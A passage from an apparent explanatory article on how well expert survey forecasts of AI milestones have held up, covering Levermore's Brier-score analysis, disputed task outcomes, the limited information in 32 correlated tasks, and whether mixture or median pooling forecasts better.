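The experts knew something about the order of the tasks, but only enough to make up for their confident forecasts that turned out wrong. Shuffling the rounded forecasts among the tasks, while keeping each task's three years together, gives an average score of about 0.27. Levermore tried a single random reassignment and got 0.31. According to him, AI had advanced faster than expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

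### Disputed outcomes

Deciding whether AI has achieved a task requires judgement. After readers objected, Levermore reversed his verdict on two tasks. He now counted explaining the moves in a computer game as achieved and beating the best StarCraft players as not achieved, which raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. Another reader argued that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could write a good high-school essay. Levermore agreed that counting that task as achieved would be reasonable, and this alone would have raised the score to 0.24.

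One survey question asked about a system that could write Python code to sort a list, given only a description of a sorted list and some examples. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts thought large language models shouldn't qualify, because their training data already include sorting programs. Levermore counted them because he took the restriction to apply only to what the system is given during the task, not to its training data.

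Scoring is harder when a task is feasible but nobody has done it. The experts gave AI a 90% chance of beating humans at the game Angry Birds within six years. Levermore marked this as not achieved, but he thinks that is mainly because no laboratory seriously tried. Scoring only public achievements makes AI progress look slower than it is under the survey's definition, and can penalize forecasts that were right.

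### What 32 tasks can show

Even if the outcomes were undisputed, we couldn't learn much from 32 tasks. Scores in Levermore's analysis vary so widely between tasks that their average has a standard error of about 0.05, assuming the tasks are independent. The experts' average of 0.21 is less than one standard error better than the 0.25 that anyone would get by answering 50% for every task.

The tasks are far from independent. Five of the ten achieved tasks are things that large language models do: writing Python code, answering factual, open-ended and previously unanswered questions, and explaining moves in a game. If these models had arrived a few years later, all five tasks would probably have counted as not achieved. The same forecasts would then have had a Brier score of 0.11 instead of 0.21.

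The design effect from the bootstrap section roughly measures the loss. If the outcomes of each pair of tasks had a correlation of 0.2, the design effect would be $1+31\times0.2=7.2$, and the 32 tasks would provide about as much information as four or five independent ones.

It is also unclear whether success in forecasting narrow tasks carries over to HLMI. Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over a few years also do so over decades. A researcher can judge next year's translation software from current work, but that work is a much weaker guide to when machines will do everything.

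### Checks on the later rounds

A commenter on Levermore's post informally checked the 2022 forecasts. He found that ChatGPT reached several milestones within months of the survey that respondents had put about five years away, and that at least one other milestone had been reached before the results came out. He suspected that the good result for 2016 had been luck. Levermore was less critical, noting that the median for answering open-ended questions had fallen from 10 years to about 3, but he agreed that respondents seemed poorly informed about recent work outside their own specialities.

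The forecasts for mathematics may also have been too late. The 2016 medians gave AI an even chance of winning the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates, within 35 years and of proving publishable theorems within 50. Grace and colleagues mention that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. The Olympiad is a different contest, but this result is hard to reconcile with a Putnam win around 2051. Respondents in 2023 still expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems.

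The ten-year dates from the 2016 survey passed in 2026, so analysts can now score the fixed-years answers for those dates without fitting curves. In the fixed-probabilities half, the median 50% year has now passed for 28 of Levermore's 32 tasks, compared with 8 when he wrote. Those forecasts imply that at least 17 of the tasks should be feasible by now. Forecasts from the 2023 round will be ready for scoring soon, since its respondents gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance by 2033.

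### Could the tasks settle which pooling rule is best?

Levermore scored only one summary of the answers, so his scores can't show whether the mixture or the median forecasts better. An analyst could use the published data to compare the two directly by fitting a curve to each respondent's answers about each task, combining the curves under each rule, and computing the Brier scores for the same date.

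The result would probably be inconclusive. Suppose the mixture gave 30% for every task and the pointwise median gave 20%, since the mixture is typically higher in the early part of a curve. If 31% of the tasks had happened, as in 2023, the mixture would score 0.215 and the median 0.228. It would take more than 200 independent tasks for a difference that small to exceed twice its standard error.

A comparison over five or ten years would also favour whichever rule suited the pace of progress in that period. The mixture gives optimists more influence over the early years than the median does, so it does better when AI advances quickly and worse when progress is slow. Scores from several periods with different rates of progress would be more convincing, but the oldest ESPAI forecasts are only ten years old.
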